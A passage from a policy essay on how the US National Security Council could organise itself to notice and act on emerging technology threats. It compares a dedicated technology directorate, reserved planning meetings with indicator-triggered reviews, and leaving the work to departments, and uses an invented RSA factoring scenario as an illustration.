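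| Bring in people who know both technology and security | Generalists misjudge a technical danger | Expert staff in a new directorate |
| Help White House offices coordinate | Security, economic and science staff duplicate or contradict each other's work | Officials who work for two offices |
| Coordinate departments so that policy reflects diplomatic, economic, legal and ethical concerns | One department's interests decide the outcome | Working-level committees under the directorate |
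| Maintain regular contact with companies and universities | Officials learn late of advances outside government | A deputy with credibility among technologists |
| Avoid "over-securitizing" technology | Fear of risks blocks useful research and trade | Officials who also work for the economic council |

Some of these aims conflict. Presenting AI as an urgent security threat makes the national security adviser more likely to spend time on it, but it also encourages officials to see the technology mainly as a threat. The plan also provides too little contact with industry, because it relies on one well-connected deputy rather than a regular way to exchange information.

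### The deputy and the directorate

The new deputy would be a "polymath" who could cover a wide range of security issues and balance competing priorities. The deputy would oversee the existing Cyber Directorate and a new Emerging Technology Directorate, which McCord and Weinberg thought would bring influence in the White House. They left open whether proposed directorates for space and for telecommunications and supply chains should report to the deputy too. The deputy would also have direct access to the national security adviser, who decides what the cabinet discusses.

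Several directors in the Emerging Technology Directorate would each follow a group of threats, lead working-level committees and handle other topics as they arose. The directorate would also scan constantly for new risks, which Weinberg told Federal News Network should be one of its key features because technology threats differ so much. American competitiveness in quantum computing, for instance, has little in common with a disinformation campaign.

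Regular reviews would adjust the directorate's coverage and expertise. Suppose the scan picks up the falling price of DNA machines. At the next review, the senior director notices that nobody on the team knows biology and borrows a specialist from the health department. The specialist convenes the departments, writes a paper and sends it to the deputies. Without the review, the scan might have produced an alarming report that no one was responsible for acting on.

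The Biden administration soon set up a technology directorate, which its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, calls an "engine room" in *Are the US and China in a Tech War?*. But a 2026 executive order on AI gave the NSC no role, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*.

### One official with two bosses

McCord and Weinberg would make several of the directorate's staff "dual-hatted": each would hold posts in two bodies and report to the heads of both. Some would split their time between the NSC and the National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy for the president, and others between the NSC and OSTP. The deputy could also have a formal post at OSTP.

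The NSC might want to restrict exports of the DNA machines while the economic council worries about American manufacturers. If each office writes its own paper, the deputies may be the first to see the conflict. A dual-hatted director has to satisfy both bosses, so has reason to put the security risk and the lost sales into one paper from the start. McCord and Weinberg think this arrangement is especially useful for export controls and supply chains. They add that sharing staff can avoid duplication and so limit the growth of the White House.

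Their precedent is the Directorate of International Economic Affairs, known as "Intecon", where they say a similar structure has worked. They don't explain how they judged its success, and they admit that dual-hatting can complicate the bureaucracy and slow teams down. Dual-hatting also can't settle a real disagreement between the two bosses, although it may reveal one earlier.

When an official reports to both the NSC and OSTP, the two offices may not have equal influence. Dean Ball, who worked at OSTP under the second Trump administration, told Statecraft that OSTP has no formal power and controls no budget. He likened it to the NSC's "little brother", especially on technology. The shared official therefore has good reason to put the NSC's requests first, and the scientific side of the job may then exist in name only. The two offices can also work together without sharing staff. Under a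 2026 strategy for national security science, MeriTalk reports, the offices are to coordinate more detailed plans for particular technologies.

At the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Schulman and Riikonen went further and proposed a deputy who would report to the heads of all three offices. They found weaknesses in each. The NSC is the best at bringing departments together but tends to treat technology and trade as side issues. The economic council is poor at checking whether departments carry out decisions, and OSTP seldom uses its power to convene departments. But they called changes to the organisation chart "only a first step", of little use without talent, incentives and accountability. Their main aim was to compete with China, which differs somewhat from guarding against dangerous technology. An official whose job is to keep American biotechnology ahead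 may regard safety rules for DNA machines as an obstacle.

### What a separate office might cost

The virus from those machines also shows how hard it is to draw the office's boundaries. McCord and Weinberg include engineered biological threats among their concerns, but they would leave pandemics outside the technology deputy's remit. The virus is a technology threat in its cause and a pandemic in its effects, so two offices could each assume that the other was handling it.

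Official definitions don't help much. The White House's *National Strategy for CET* (2020) covers "critical and emerging technologies" that the NSC has identified and assessed as critical or potentially critical, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *President Trump Releases Report on Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). That definition can't help find technologies the NSC has overlooked, because it includes only those the NSC has already noticed. Some participants in Schulman and Riikonen's project dismissed lists of critical technologies as "laundry lists", while others wanted them to target policy and track results. The vague label seems a manageable problem, since regular reviews would at least let the directorate correct its list.

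Another deputy would also compete for the national security adviser's attention. McCord and Weinberg concede that the post could bring more process and unnecessary meetings. Some people would rather revive the deputy for transnational issues, and McCord and Weinberg reply that there may be good reason to have both. Having both would increase the competition for the adviser's attention. Their plan also dates from when the NSC staff was much larger. After the dismissals of 2025, a team of five would have made up more than a tenth of the remaining policy experts.

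The NSC may also be the wrong place for the office. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to study cyber defence, wanted one person in the White House to be accountable for the subject. Samantha Ravich, a member of the commission, explains in FDD's *Coaching the Cyber Team* (2025) that it considered the NSC staff for the role but thought the NSC poorly suited to dealing with companies and overseeing budgets, which the work required. It therefore recommended the Office of the National Cyber Director, which later took no position on leading the quantum strategy. McCord and Weinberg's plan, described here, puts the technology office in the NSC, although contact with companies is among their own criteria. They also set out an alternative that would put most of the expertise in the departments.

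A separate unit could isolate technology from the rest of the NSC's work. The China and Russia directorates may stop thinking about technology once someone else has the job. Smith's argument supports spreading technologists across existing teams, and Kirchhoff himself wants a "thin layer" of them throughout government. A handful of specialists in one directorate can't attend every meeting on China, trade or health, and the generalists in those meetings may not know when to call them. Dual-hatting reduces this problem for economic and science policy, but McCord and Weinberg do not propose it for the regional directorates.

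The new directorate would also be vulnerable to crises. McCord and Weinberg expect its staff to take on ad hoc topics alongside their scanning, but include no rule to protect the scanning. If a foreign government hacked a major AI company, the technology directors would be the obvious people to help with the response, and their work on DNA machines would probably stop until the crisis was over.

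## The case for reserved meetings and fixed routines

The technology directorate that McCord and Weinberg proposed would have had specialists and a senior patron, but no reserved time with decision-makers. Its staff might finish their paper on DNA machines and then wait months for a meeting. Some former officials therefore want the White House to reserve certain meetings for long-range subjects and adopt rules that bring a subject back on a set date.

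Officials can't rely on spare time to think about long-range threats, as Julianne Smith explains in *Our Overworked Security Bureaucracy*. As deputy national security adviser to Vice President Joe Biden, she often spent four to six hours a day in consecutive meetings, on subjects from Syria to North Korea, and also faced 150 to 500 emails. She had almost no chance to think beyond the next day, and many colleagues told her they didn't either. Headlines also took up officials' time. In 2012, after a short video about the Ugandan militia leader Joseph Kony drew more than 70 million viewers, the White House called senior officials together to review the search for him. Smith doubts that Kony deserved their time more than other problems did, but ignoring the video would have raised questions about American influence. Few long-range threats get such publicity, so officials need another way to make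 time for them.

### Eisenhower's two boards

President Eisenhower gave planning its own forum. In the Wilson Center's *Anticipatory Governance* (2012), David Abshire, a former ambassador to NATO, traced the idea to the Second World War. American commanders had failed to foresee German attacks at Kasserine Pass and in the Battle of the Bulge, and a rumour that Japan planned to attack Pearl Harbor had seemed ridiculous in January 1941. Eisenhower wanted a structure that would make officials consider what they did not expect.

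President Eisenhower's Planning Board drafted long-term policy, while his Operations Coordinating Board oversaw how the departments carried policy out. Both consisted of senior officials from the departments. The Planning Board, which Robert Cutler led for several years, usually met at least twice a week, and the coordinating board met about once a week. The Planning Board's papers went to the National Security Council, which met almost every week, usually with the president presiding. The Planning Board's members therefore knew that a finished paper would soon reach someone who could act on it.

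*Enabling Decision* (Brimley, Rand and colleagues, 2015) describes Eisenhower's boards as the first attempt to separate strategic planning from daily management. Grenoble's Belfer Center paper credits them with laying the basis for decades of competition with the Soviet Union. That is hard to verify, because Eisenhower also took an unusual personal interest in strategy. Early in his presidency he had three teams argue for rival policies towards the Soviet Union. He insisted that George Kennan lead one of them, although his secretary of state objected that Kennan had attacked him during the campaign. When the teams could not agree on what their plans had in common, Abshire said, Eisenhower stood up and drew the plans together himself. A president less interested in planning might have got much less from the same boards.

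Even Eisenhower thought the process too bureaucratic. John F. Kennedy abolished both boards in early 1961 and relied more on a small circle of trusted advisers. This cut a good deal of paperwork but also ended the regular meetings on long-range policy.

### Planning bodies under Bush and Obama

Later presidents restored parts of this system on a smaller scale. In George W. Bush's second term, his national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, set up a small staff to coordinate the departments' planning offices. To develop strategy and plans, Hadley's team then created the National Security Policy Planning Committee, an interagency policy committee of named under secretaries and deputies from the main departments. But the presidential directive Grenoble cites for it dates from 28 August 2008, less than five months before Bush left office. Grenoble does not say how often the committee met or what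 it produced, so it is hard to judge whether the design worked.

The Obama administration had a working-level committee for strategic planning and added a "foresight process" in which the deputies discussed long-term trends. In June 2015, officials told Brimley and colleagues that senior staff were meeting on long-term trends more often than before, and that the White House had cut deputies' and principals' meetings by 20 to 30 per cent in six months. The deputies had been meeting hundreds of times a year. Even if that meant only 200 meetings, a 20 per cent cut would free 40 slots a year, and a monthly session on long-range threats would need 12. The deputies therefore lacked time partly because of how the White House used them.

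None of these accounts mentions a decision that came out of the foresight meetings. The closest thing to a concrete result is a 2011–2012 review of the Indian Ocean, in which agencies considered long-term American interests in a region they had never before treated as a whole. Grenoble says crises hampered both the Bush and Obama efforts by distracting senior leaders or pulling key staff onto other tasks.

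Timing probably hurt them too. In the White House Transition Project's *The Transfer of Security While in the Middle of Politics* (2017), Julianne Smith says that the beginning of an administration is the only real chance to change the NSC's structure. Hadley's committee came at the end of Bush's presidency, and Susan Rice, Obama's last national security adviser, began her reforms late in his. Neither had long to show a successor that the meetings were worth keeping.

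### Committees divided by time horizon

Grenoble's 2024 plan would bring back Eisenhower's separation of planning from operations. One standing committee would develop strategy, another would prepare long-range and contingency plans, and a third would check whether policies were working. The existing regional and subject committees would keep handling crises and current policy. Grenoble takes the model from military operations, where a strategy team hands its work to planners, who pass it to an operations team, and a separate group assesses the results.

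Grenoble wants the deputies, the principals and the president all to hold regular sessions on the new committees' work. He asks for "monthly and quarterly intervals", but it is unclear how often each of the three would meet. He would staff the committees by merging or trimming existing ones, and lend military planners to other departments so that those departments could do more of the work themselves.

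This arrangement would suit the early stages of the DNA problem, because the strategy committee could follow the falling price of the machines for years without having to deal with current outbreaks. But technology can make a long-range problem urgent very quickly. If a company started selling a machine that can make a whole virus, the subject would pass to a committee whose members had not been following it. An official who covers a subject at every stage avoids this handover, but has to drop the long-range work whenever the subject produces a crisis. Grenoble's division seems better for threats that develop slowly and give clear notice before they become urgent.

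### Fuerth's plan

*Anticipatory Governance Practical Upgrades* (Fuerth and Faber, 2012) makes the most detailed case for routines. Leon Fuerth, who spent eight years in the White House as Vice President Al Gore's national security adviser, developed the ideas over a decade and tested them in 2011 in workshops with current and former officials. Every proposal had to use very few resources, require no new law, and fit existing White House processes.

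The plan rests on foresight, which Fuerth and Faber define as the disciplined analysis of alternative futures. Unlike prediction, it involves considering several outcomes and working out what each would mean for decisions today. Their examples in 2012 included machines that could take over white-collar work and technologies that would let people direct human evolution. Intelligence agencies produce some foresight, but they concentrate on near-term foreign threats and may not analyse domestic policy. An intelligence report on DNA machines might therefore leave out the American companies that make them.

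A foresight unit of five to ten people in the White House would look for early signs of major change, work through the possible consequences, and link them to current policy. It could report to the White House chief of staff, the vice president, or jointly to the heads of the security, economic and domestic policy councils. It would draw on planning offices across the government, and its resources could not be used for crisis work. Fuerth and Faber admit that keeping the unit apart from daily business may isolate it, and they suggest finding the right distance by trial and error.

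Others would give long-range planning to the departments collectively. According to a monograph from INSS, a research institute at the National Defense University, such planning "more properly belongs to the interagency as a whole", with the deputies and principals vetting the results. Fuerth and Faber offer a partial compromise, a "virtual" unit whose members stay in their departments and work together remotely under a director in the White House.

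**The broker.** Fuerth and Faber think that good analysis of the future often exists already but seldom reaches policymakers. They would assign staff to find the points that matter for current decisions and put them on the agendas of the Deputies and Principals Committees. More senior officials, one in the White House and one in each department, would add long-range points to decision papers and choose a good moment to raise them, such as a flight on Air Force One. For the DNA machines, a broker might notice that the deputies were about to discuss a trade deal on laboratory equipment and include a page on the risk in the papers for that meeting.

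This may be the most useful part of the plan. Fuerth and Faber list several disasters that they think need not have surprised anyone, including the flooding of New Orleans in 2005. Experts had known for decades that the levees were inadequate, and officials ignored efforts to draw attention to the problem. A new scanning unit would have added little, but a broker with access to the right meeting might have helped.

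The deputies would hold a series of meetings on long-range subjects throughout an administration, and their ordinary papers would include a section on long-term effects. Once or twice a year they would spend two hours reviewing priorities. Fuerth and Faber suggest the first Monday in October, before the White House issues its planning guidance and starts preparing the State of the Union address. Departments would know the date well in advance and could prepare proposals for it. To free the deputies' time, officials below them would make more of the operational decisions.

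**Indicators that trigger a report.** Every policy recommendation to the president would state its main assumptions and expected results, with dates and costs. It would also name the information to monitor, how often to check it, who was responsible, and what finding would automatically start a review. A White House official would make sure that warnings reached the right people. Officials would also review each policy on a set date, even if no finding had triggered a review.

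At the Wilson Center event, Sandy Berger, Bill Clinton's second national security adviser, gave an example of what happens without such a system. During the 1992–93 transition, Brent Scowcroft, the outgoing president's national security adviser, told him that the United States was sending 20,000 soldiers to Somalia to clear supply lines and would have them out before the inauguration. They stayed, the mission shifted towards hunting a warlord, and the operation ended badly in the "Black Hawk Down" battle. Under Fuerth's rule, the withdrawal date would have been a written expectation, and missing it would have forced a review. The new administration might still have chosen to keep the soldiers there, but it would have had to do so openly.

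Fuerth and Faber attach these triggers to existing policies, which limits their use for emerging threats. If the government has no policy on DNA machines, it has no assumptions whose failure could set off an alarm. The foresight unit would first have to notice the machines, and the deputies would have to agree that they were worth tracking.

### Fuerth's answers to critics

Some reviewers told Fuerth and Faber that the report contained too many recommendations to carry out. They reply that the recommendations are options to choose from, and they outline a smaller trial in one or a few policy areas. The national security adviser or a deputy would lead the foresight work, three to six borrowed staff would collect and edit the analysis, and the president would review long-range concerns twice a year.

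Others feared an expensive new bureaucracy. The plan requires no additional staff, but it would have to take people from other White House work, and Congress limits their number. The loss to that other work would be greater now than in 2012. After the dismissals of 2025, a foresight unit of ten would have taken at least a fifth of the NSC's remaining policy experts.

Fuerth and Faber answer critics who wanted to change the agencies' culture first by arguing that the White House can change its procedures much faster, and that new procedures can influence the culture. This is plausible for something like a section in the deputies' papers, which staff have to fill in whatever they think of it, but less plausible for the quality of what they write there.

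The hardest criticism to answer is that presidents have tried similar reforms before and they did not last. Fuerth and Faber agree that this is largely true, and they blame a bureaucracy that resists change unless the president is personally engaged. *The Long Road to Strategic Foresight in the Federal Government* (National Academy of Public Administration, 2016) describes foresight's popularity as fleeting. A 1974 House rule called on committees to study the future. In 1985 Gore, then a congressman, proposed an office to analyse trends over the next 20 years, and in 2005 the State Department led a planning project that looked about as far ahead. If such efforts last only while a leader cares about them, a routine may do more to help a president who is already interested than to constrain one who is not.

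The plan's supporters included four former national security advisers, among them Berger and Hadley, though not all supporters backed every recommendation. But it is easier to endorse reserved time for the future after leaving office than to protect it while in office. In NAPA's *Can We Finally Link Foresight To Policy?* (2016), Fuerth wrote that the United States still had no office or mechanism at the top of government for scanning the horizon as a whole. He thought new administrations listened poorly on the subject because they had just won an election and were sure of their plans.

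### Routines for an ordinary day

Because even a monthly meeting leaves most days for other business, Fuerth and Faber also want to use the information officials already receive every day. They would add a "red cell" to the President's Daily Briefing, an intelligence summary, to test its analysis against unlikely or distant possibilities. They also suggest short papers that connect a long-range issue to something in the news, and a "chief of contingency" who would gather information on one possible event and plan for it.

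| Daily routine | Who has proposed it | Intended for technology threats? |
|---|---|---|
| A long-range challenge in the president's intelligence briefing | Fuerth and Faber | Only as part of long-range risks in general |
| Short notes tied to current news | Fuerth and Faber | Only as part of long-range risks in general |
| A named owner for each threat | Fuerth and Faber; McCord and Weinberg | Yes, in McCord and Weinberg's directorate |
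| A regular item in the morning staff meeting | Nobody discussed here; inferred from the other routines | It could be |

All four are ideas, and none comes with a documented example of an administration using it for a technology threat. Clinton's senior advisers did meet daily about terrorism in December 1999, but they expected attacks within weeks. A daily item on a danger ten years away would soon become tedious, so a weekly item in the morning meeting, with a different owner reporting each time, seems more realistic. The red cell has a similar weakness, because a president who reads an unlikely scenario every morning may start skipping that page.

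Naming an owner is probably the most valuable of these routines, for the same reason that an issue needs a director, and it requires few resources. The owner still needs enough time to follow the subject and a way to reach the deputies.

### An illustration: the factoring record

RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure only as long as nobody can work out which two prime numbers multiply to make a very large number. Researchers compete to factor published challenge numbers, and the record indicates how long a key must be to resist attack. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020, but it rose to 862 bits on 3 September 2026 and to 896 bits on 19 September, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Both teams used ordinary computing hardware and AI coding agents, so the records are not evidence of progress in quantum computing.

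The rest of this example is invented to show how a system like Fuerth's might have handled the news.

Suppose that in 2024 the deputies approved a plan to remove the last 1,024-bit RSA keys from federal systems by the end of 2030. The plan assumes that only a few governments could break such keys before then. It names a cyber director on the NSC staff as the owner, who must check the public record for the largest RSA key factored every month. If a new record exceeds 850 bits, the deputies must get a note within three working days.

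The threshold has to be well below 1,024 bits, since an alarm at that level would go off only after someone had broken a key of that size. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the remaining margin. For the best known method on ordinary computers, the work needed to factor a number N grows approximately as:

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this estimate, going from 829 to 896 bits takes about seven times as much work. Going from 896 to 1,024 bits takes about 30 times as much, which a well-funded group might manage, while going from 896 to 2,048 bits, a common key length today, takes about 35 billion times as much. The formula ignores many practical details, but the old keys are clearly far more vulnerable than the modern ones.

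The record of 3 September sets off the alarm. By 9 September the owner has sent a one-page note explaining what happened, which assumption is now in doubt, why 2,048-bit keys are not at risk from this method, and what decision is needed. When the second record arrives ten days later, the owner updates the note. The deputies already have a long-range session scheduled for Monday 5 October, so nobody has to argue for a special meeting.

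At that session the deputies can keep the 2030 deadline, bring it forward, or wait until someone factors a 1,024-bit number. Suppose they move the deadline to the end of 2027 and give departments 60 days to list the old keys they still use. The minutes record which official will collect the lists and that the new alarm is set at 950 bits. The deputies can't give orders to banks or power companies, so they also have to name someone to contact those companies. Otherwise they would repeat the gap that GAO found in the government's quantum plans.

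Cyber specialists would have noticed these records without any routine. The routine adds a date by which senior officials must respond, and a written assumption that shows why the news matters. Officials might still have dropped the monthly check during the six years without a new record, because it would have found nothing.

This case is also unusually easy, because the record is a single public number whose link to the danger is well understood. For DNA machines, the owner might track the price, the length of DNA they can produce, and the number sold. Some of those figures may be company secrets, and experts could disagree about which level should cause alarm. A threshold can still be useful, as long as the owner is also allowed to raise concerns that no indicator captures.

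### Cancelled meetings, unread reports and postponed decisions

A crisis can still displace a reserved meeting. If a coup took place on 5 October, the day of the deputies' session, the national security adviser could postpone the session, and no routine described here could prevent that. Berger said that such systems work only if the president wants them to. He also observed that the White House is more likely to pull sharper planners into daily policy. Reserving a meeting therefore accomplishes little unless the White House also keeps the people who prepare it out of daily policy.

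Peter Feaver, who worked on strategic planning for Bush's NSC staff, doubts that procedure is the real problem. He told the White House Transition Project panel that if an arrangement between agencies looks dysfunctional but persists, it probably suits someone powerful. He argued that the NSC staff is so close to the president that its lasting habits usually reflect what the president wants. On this view, if a White House keeps cancelling its long-range sessions, the president probably doesn't value them much. But Feaver allows for mistakes, and a president may want to plan ahead without noticing how often the staff postpone the sessions. A rule that every cancelled session must get a new date within a month would at least expose the pattern. Grenoble would go further and have Congress require more long-range reports.

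Reports can also fail, because busy people do not read them. Fuerth and Faber expected their own report to end up in the pile of "guilt reading" that officials put aside for calmer times. They also warn that too many required sections make decision papers less useful, and that staff may fill in a section on the future only because it is required. Notes sent only when an indicator crosses a threshold should be read more often, because they are rare and contain news. But a threat can grow without crossing the threshold, so the fixed review date is still necessary.

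Even at a well-attended meeting, officials may hear an excellent briefing on long-term trends, agree that the subject is important, and return to their departments with nothing to do. FAS's *The National Security Council's Decision-Making Process* adds that agencies can in effect veto options that threaten their interests, so the president often sees only proposals that preserve the status quo. A deputies' slot could make the problem worse if it makes a weak consensus look like a decision.

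The Obama administration's Atrocities Prevention Board considered how agencies should respond to emerging dangers of mass violence. Brimley and colleagues call it a good example of forward thinking but say it had too little power over implementation. They recommend that staff write memos that set out several options, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and record serious disagreements for the deputies and principals. They also want each NSC directorate to work with the White House budget office, because officials tend to assume that a presidential speech alone will change what departments spend. Fuerth and Faber's October meeting falls before the planning guidance, so a decision to replace old encryption keys could still influence the next budget.

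## The case for leaving the work to departments

A technology directorate and regular meetings on long-range threats would give the White House more to do. Many former officials think it already does too much. They would leave most of the work to the departments, which have the experts, the budgets and the legal powers, and involve the White House mainly in decisions that only a president can make.

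### What departments can do that the NSC can't

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) shows how departments can handle an issue themselves. It checks whether foreign purchases of American companies, including technology companies, would endanger national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* reports that the treasury secretary chairs the nine-member committee and that the NSC may take part only as an observer. Once the companies formally file a case, the law gives the committee 45 days for its first review, even if the president is occupied with a war. But this works because a company wants an answer and files a case, which nobody does for a virus that does not exist yet.

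Departments also control money. In the spring of 2009 Robert Gates, then secretary of defense, held 40 or 50 meetings in three months and cut 36 major weapons programmes that would have cost $330 billion to complete. One programme would have put lasers on 20 large aircraft to shoot down missiles just after launch. Gates recalls in the Miller Center's *Robert Gates Oral History, interview 1* that the lasers had a range of only 60 miles, so the aircraft would have had to circle close to the enemy's launch sites. No NSC official could have made these cuts, though Gates also needed President Obama to be willing to veto any budget that restored the programmes.

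It is less clear that departments keep working on a subject during a crisis. In his two years under George W. Bush, Gates left procurement alone because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan took all his attention. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA and then the Pentagon under Obama, says in the Miller Center's *Leon Panetta Oral History* that the hunt for al-Qaeda sometimes drew the CIA's focus away from subjects such as Iran, and that the agency did not have a good grasp of what would become the Arab Spring. The CIA's stations around the world still carried on with their ordinary work. A department is large enough to keep studying a threat during a crisis, but its specialists may have trouble getting a decision from its head.

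### How decisions move upward

Panetta thinks the White House has taken over work that belongs to the departments. He describes cabinet members as "more props than anything else" and puts the NSC staff at 400 or 500 people, all duplicating work at State and Defense. He blames proximity, because the president first hears about a crisis from an aide down the hall, who soon learns what the president thinks. The aide can then tell everyone else what the president will decide, which leaves the cabinet with less to discuss.

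Gates complained that the staff interfered in operations. At a command post in Afghanistan he found a direct line to an NSC official and told the commander to unplug it while he stood there. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, the White House sent an aide who Gates thought was there to second-guess the officers running the relief effort.

In *Memo to a New President* (2016), Kim Holmes, then at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, turned such complaints into a general argument against centralisation, which he calls "the curse of the modern NSC". He argues that presidents try to control everything because the public blames them for everything, and so their staff grows. The staff then gets involved in operational detail and calls more meetings, which leaves less time for strategy. Holmes thinks presidents should delegate more and dismiss cabinet members who fail. If he is right,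 the White House creates much of its own shortage of time, and a new technology directorate could make the shortage worse.

Gates and Panetta ran departments that were losing influence, so they had reason to resent the White House staff. Most of their examples also concern military operations, such as too many aides telephoning generals, which is a different problem from a shortage of people following DNA machines.

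Gates's record also suggests that a small staff can draw decisions up to the White House. He chaired the Deputies Committee under George H. W. Bush, when the NSC had about 50 policy staff, judging by Curlee's figures. He kept meetings under an hour, ended each with an action, and often had the president's decision the next day. Officials across the government, even at the Post Office, began asking to bring him their issues because no other process moved as fast.

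### The argument over numbers

Robert O'Brien, who became President Trump's fourth national security adviser in September 2019, acted on these complaints. In *How Trump's national security will look like*, he announced that he would cut 174 policy positions to "well under 120" by early 2020. He argued that the staff should coordinate policy and check that departments carried it out, without duplicating the work of diplomats, officers and intelligence analysts. Most of the departing staff would return to their departments at the end of their normal tours.

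In the 2025 article *Now is the time to get the National Security Council right*, O'Brien and Gray, his former chief of staff, proposed cutting the policy staff much further, to 60. Dismissals that spring soon took the staff below that number.

| Administration | NSC policy staff | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, 1962 | 12 | O'Brien |
| Carter | 35 | O'Brien |
| Clinton | About 100 | Curlee |
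| George W. Bush | About 100 in the first term, or about 204 after September 2001 | O'Brien; Curlee |
| Obama, at its peak | 222 | Curlee |
| Trump, after the first-term cuts | About 110 or 119 | O’Brien and Gray; Curlee |
| Biden, at the end | 186 | Curlee |

People on both sides use these numbers loosely. Panetta's 400 or 500 probably includes support staff. O'Brien and Gray call their 110 a two-thirds reduction from the Obama level, but 110 is about half of 222. A two-thirds cut would have started from about 330, so they may have compared their policy staff with Obama's entire staff.

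Staff size also predicts behaviour poorly, and how a president uses the staff seems to matter more. By Curlee's count, the Bush and Obama staffs were similar in size, but critics complained that Obama's interfered too much and that Bush's could not stop Vice President Cheney and Defense Secretary Rumsfeld from going around it.

The mix of staff also matters for technology threats. O'Brien merged some of the subject directorates and put more emphasis on the regional ones. He also handed the international economics team to the National Economic Council, although McCord and Weinberg later cited that team as a model of shared staff. Regional directorates may suit a contest with China, but none would clearly be responsible for a virus that anyone could make.

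Gans (2020) reported in *Enacting Trump’s Revenge Campaign* that Washington broadly agreed the NSC had grown far too large, but he was uneasy about O'Brien's cuts because the choice of whom to remove suggested that the White House cared more about purity than efficiency. O'Brien and Gray later wrote that loyalty to the president's agenda "should be a given". A smaller staff can still give honest advice, but it probably won't if people lose their jobs for doing so.

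### The department-centred plan

The second option in McCord and Weinberg's Brookings paper would move most of the NSC's technology experts into the departments. The national security adviser might keep one coordinator to bring officials together, who would have no large staff and would not drive policy. An agency with the right expertise would lead on each subject. The National Science Foundation, for example, might lead on new research into security-related technology. In the fullest version, NSC staff would coordinate from the top offices of every department.

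Departments would also have to strengthen their own expertise. The intelligence agencies would hire more technologists, Commerce and Treasury would learn to forecast technology markets, and State would build alliances around technology. McCord and Weinberg thought the Pentagon was furthest ahead, although it contributed too little to policy discussions with other departments. They expected these changes to take longer than reorganising the NSC but to outlast a single administration.

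The health department might take the lead on the DNA machines, since it already employs biologists. An NSC official in the health secretary's office could learn from a colleague at Commerce that export rules didn't cover the machines, and the two could prepare one paper for both secretaries. But each official would depend on a secretary for access and information. If the health secretary lost interest, the coordinator might be the only person in the White House to notice.

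In 2025 the White House dismissed experts without first building up the departments. The dismissals are therefore not a fair test of this plan, though they show the danger of carrying out only half of it. AFSA, which represents American diplomats, thinks a rigorous NSC process would have prevented the closure of El Paso's airspace.

### A division of labour

Schulman and Riikonen would instead split the work between the White House and the departments. They would create a Technology Competition Coordination Office in the White House under their proposed deputy. Staff from many agencies would work there on promoting American technology, protecting it, and cooperating with allies. The office would specify in written guidance who must act, by when, and how to measure success. The departments would write their own detailed plans and make the daily decisions, such as whether to approve a particular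 export.

The White House would also get some control over departments' spending. Each year the deputy and the budget director would sign joint guidance for the departments, then review their spending proposals against it. If a department used its legal powers badly, the new office and the budget office would agree on a "get well plan" with it, which might bring more staff, money or authority. Departments would train specialists in fields such as export controls and give them a career path.

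This seems more workable than either extreme, because it leaves expertise in the departments but makes someone else responsible for noticing when they fall behind. It would still require a substantial White House office, and Schulman and Riikonen admit that such an office could isolate technology, much as a separate directorate might.

### Who decides which chips to sell?

Defenders of a strong NSC reply that technology threats cross departmental boundaries. Christopher Kirchhoff, in a memo that McCord and Weinberg quote, argued that the United States "cannot rely on any one department to lead" because the consequences are military, diplomatic, economic, legal and ethical. Curlee adds that without the NSC, departments follow their own preferences. If Treasury designs sanctions without asking the CIA, it may ruin intelligence work that took years.

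Controls on exports of advanced AI chips illustrate the problem. Commerce writes the rules and issues licences, while State, Defense and Energy review applications. Their positions in a particular dispute are often confidential, but their missions suggest what each is likely to want:

- **Commerce** has to protect national security, but it also promotes American exports, so it has reason to worry about losing sales to foreign rivals.
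- **Defense** wants to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and military intelligence systems.
- **State** needs cooperation from allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking equipment, so it may prefer rules they will accept.
- **Energy**, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, worries about supercomputers that could help other countries design nuclear weapons.
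- **Treasury** does not normally review the licences, but it restricts some American investment in Chinese technology and will want the two sets of rules to fit together.

The departments can usually settle an argument over a single export licence. A committee chaired by Commerce considers it, and a department that disagrees can appeal to more senior officials and eventually to the president. The departments find it harder to agree on which chips to restrict.

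Suppose the government could ban all sales of advanced chips to China, allow only weaker chips, or judge each sale separately. Suppose also that Defense prefers the ban, State prefers allowing weaker chips because allies would accept that rule, and Commerce prefers judging each sale. If each department would choose its own favourite when in charge, naming a lead department largely settles the policy. An NSC process could instead show the president all three options and the drawbacks of each, though the president might still choose badly.

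A lead department may also do too little. In 2018 Congress passed an export control law meant to cover "emerging" and "foundational" technologies essential to national security. Schulman and Riikonen criticise the Commerce Department for carrying it out slowly. In August 2020 the department was still asking the public how to define a foundational technology. The White House shares the blame, since the law required the president to lead the departments in identifying these technologies.

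Even investment screening, where departments have long worked together, may need more help from the White House. Just Security's *The Missing Convener* (2026) argues that the United States now has so many investment rules that they will form a coherent system only if the NSC can coordinate the departments.

### Common ground

The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. O'Brien and Curlee disagree sharply about the NSC's recent history, but both take as their model the system of Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser. Under it, the White House gathers the departments' views, presents them fairly and leaves operations to the departments. The two sides' preferred staff sizes also overlap. Curlee wants 100 to 200 policy staff, and Holmes would closely question any NSC staff above 150.

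Holmes also concedes that the NSC is the only national security body that can "stay ahead of events", provided it does more than manage crises. He would give the White House separate directorates for cyber security and for chemical and biological threats, so even his streamlined staff would have a directorate that could handle the issue of DNA machines. Grenoble wants much more planning at the NSC, but his Belfer Center paper also calls for more strategists and planners in the departments.

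Both sides therefore depend on experienced department staff, who are scarce. Covington's *Update on Current CFIUS Operations and Key Takeaways from 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a busy committee with fewer resources, especially fewer seasoned career staff. The law firm adds that the government's relatively small group of experienced national security officials must also handle newer rules on outbound investment, connected vehicles and data security. Moving technology work out of the White House would add to their load, and so would a larger NSC that asked them for more papers.

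## The case that low priority is a choice, and sometimes the right one

The reforms described so far assume that something in the system keeps technology threats away from senior officials. Some sceptics reply that the system does roughly what presidents want, so a new committee or deadline will change little. Others think that a distant threat can sensibly wait. The two arguments often appear together but need different evidence, because whether a president put off a threat on purpose doesn't determine whether the delay does harm.

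### Procedure follows the president

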